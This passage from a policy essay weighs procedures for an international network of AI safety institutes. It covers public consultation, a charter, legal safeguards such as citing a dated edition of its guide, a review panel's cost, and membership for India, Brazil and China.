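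Public comment would take more work. If the network received as many responses as the FSB did, reading them at two hours each would take 246 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, though it would probably receive fewer. The delay matters more than the work, because advice about AI goes out of date quickly, and a guide published in October instead of July would already be missing something. When the members start from a NIST draft, they could save time by running one consultation with NIST, as long as they announced it in every member country. They could also publish urgent advice immediately and take comments afterwards.

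A charter would be easy to write but might be hard to agree on. The American government takes part partly to advance its own interests, and may prefer to keep the network informal. Other members may fear that a formal decision rule would give Washington a written veto, although it probably already has one under consensus decision-making.

### Safeguards once law relies on its texts

The network needs stronger safeguards if the guide acquires legal consequences. The members could agree in advance what would trigger them, for example the first time a statute, a regulator or an official audit scheme cites one of their texts. Waiting until a bad rule harms a company would be too late, because auditors and regulators would already have built their systems around it.

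| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laws name a dated edition of the guide | The law goes out of date until someone updates it |
| Companies may show that another method works as well | Regulators must judge unfamiliar methods, and results are harder to compare |
| The domestic authority consults before it relies on the guide | Several months in each jurisdiction |
| Different officials write the guide and enforce the law | Few people have the skills, especially in small agencies |
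| Outsiders can ask an independent panel to review a text | Salaries, and a chance for companies to cause delay |
| Countries whose firms must comply can take part in decisions | Slower agreement, and conflict over China |

The most useful of these is to name a specific edition in law, which legislators can do without the network's permission. A law that refers to best practice "as updated" lets ten institutes change a legal duty without a vote. If the law names the July 2026 edition, a later change has no legal effect until the legislature or an agency adopts it. American federal agencies already have to name the edition when they incorporate a private standard into a rule. This approach has a serious drawback in AI, where an edition can be obsolete within a year. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code suggested a compromise for their own text, in a statement reproduced with the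 Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates only in rare cases.

The EU code already includes a right to use another method. That right would have let the testers in the hypothetical case keep records in their own way, which was better than the checklist's. Large companies would benefit most from it, because they can afford to prove that their method is as good. A regulator could help small firms by publishing the alternatives it has accepted, so that others could use them without repeating the argument.

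The FSB spends about 345,000 Swiss francs a year on management and staff for each person in its secretariat. At that rate, a four-person secretariat for the AI network's review panel would cost about 1.4 million francs a year, roughly 2 per cent of the British institute's reported budget. The bigger obstacles are that governments would have to let a small group of outsiders criticise their experts in public, and that companies would use the panel to attack advice they disliked. The panel could limit such attacks by hearing only complaints that a text went beyond the network's mandate, ignored significant comments or contained a technical error.

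Membership is the hardest question. If Indian or Brazilian testing firms had to follow the guide to win customers in Europe, their governments would have a good claim to a seat, and the members could grant it fairly easily. Chinese developers that offer models in the EU already come under the AI Act, so the same argument applies to China, but the United States wants the network to counter authoritarian influence. The members could let Chinese institutions comment on drafts without admitting them to meetings, though this would give them much less influence than a vote.

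Heavier procedures might also lead the most capable members to work outside the network. Britain and the United States already publish joint work on testing, and Britain negotiated its access to American models on its own. If those two wrote the next guide without the others, auditors would probably still use it, and the other eight members would lose what influence they have now.
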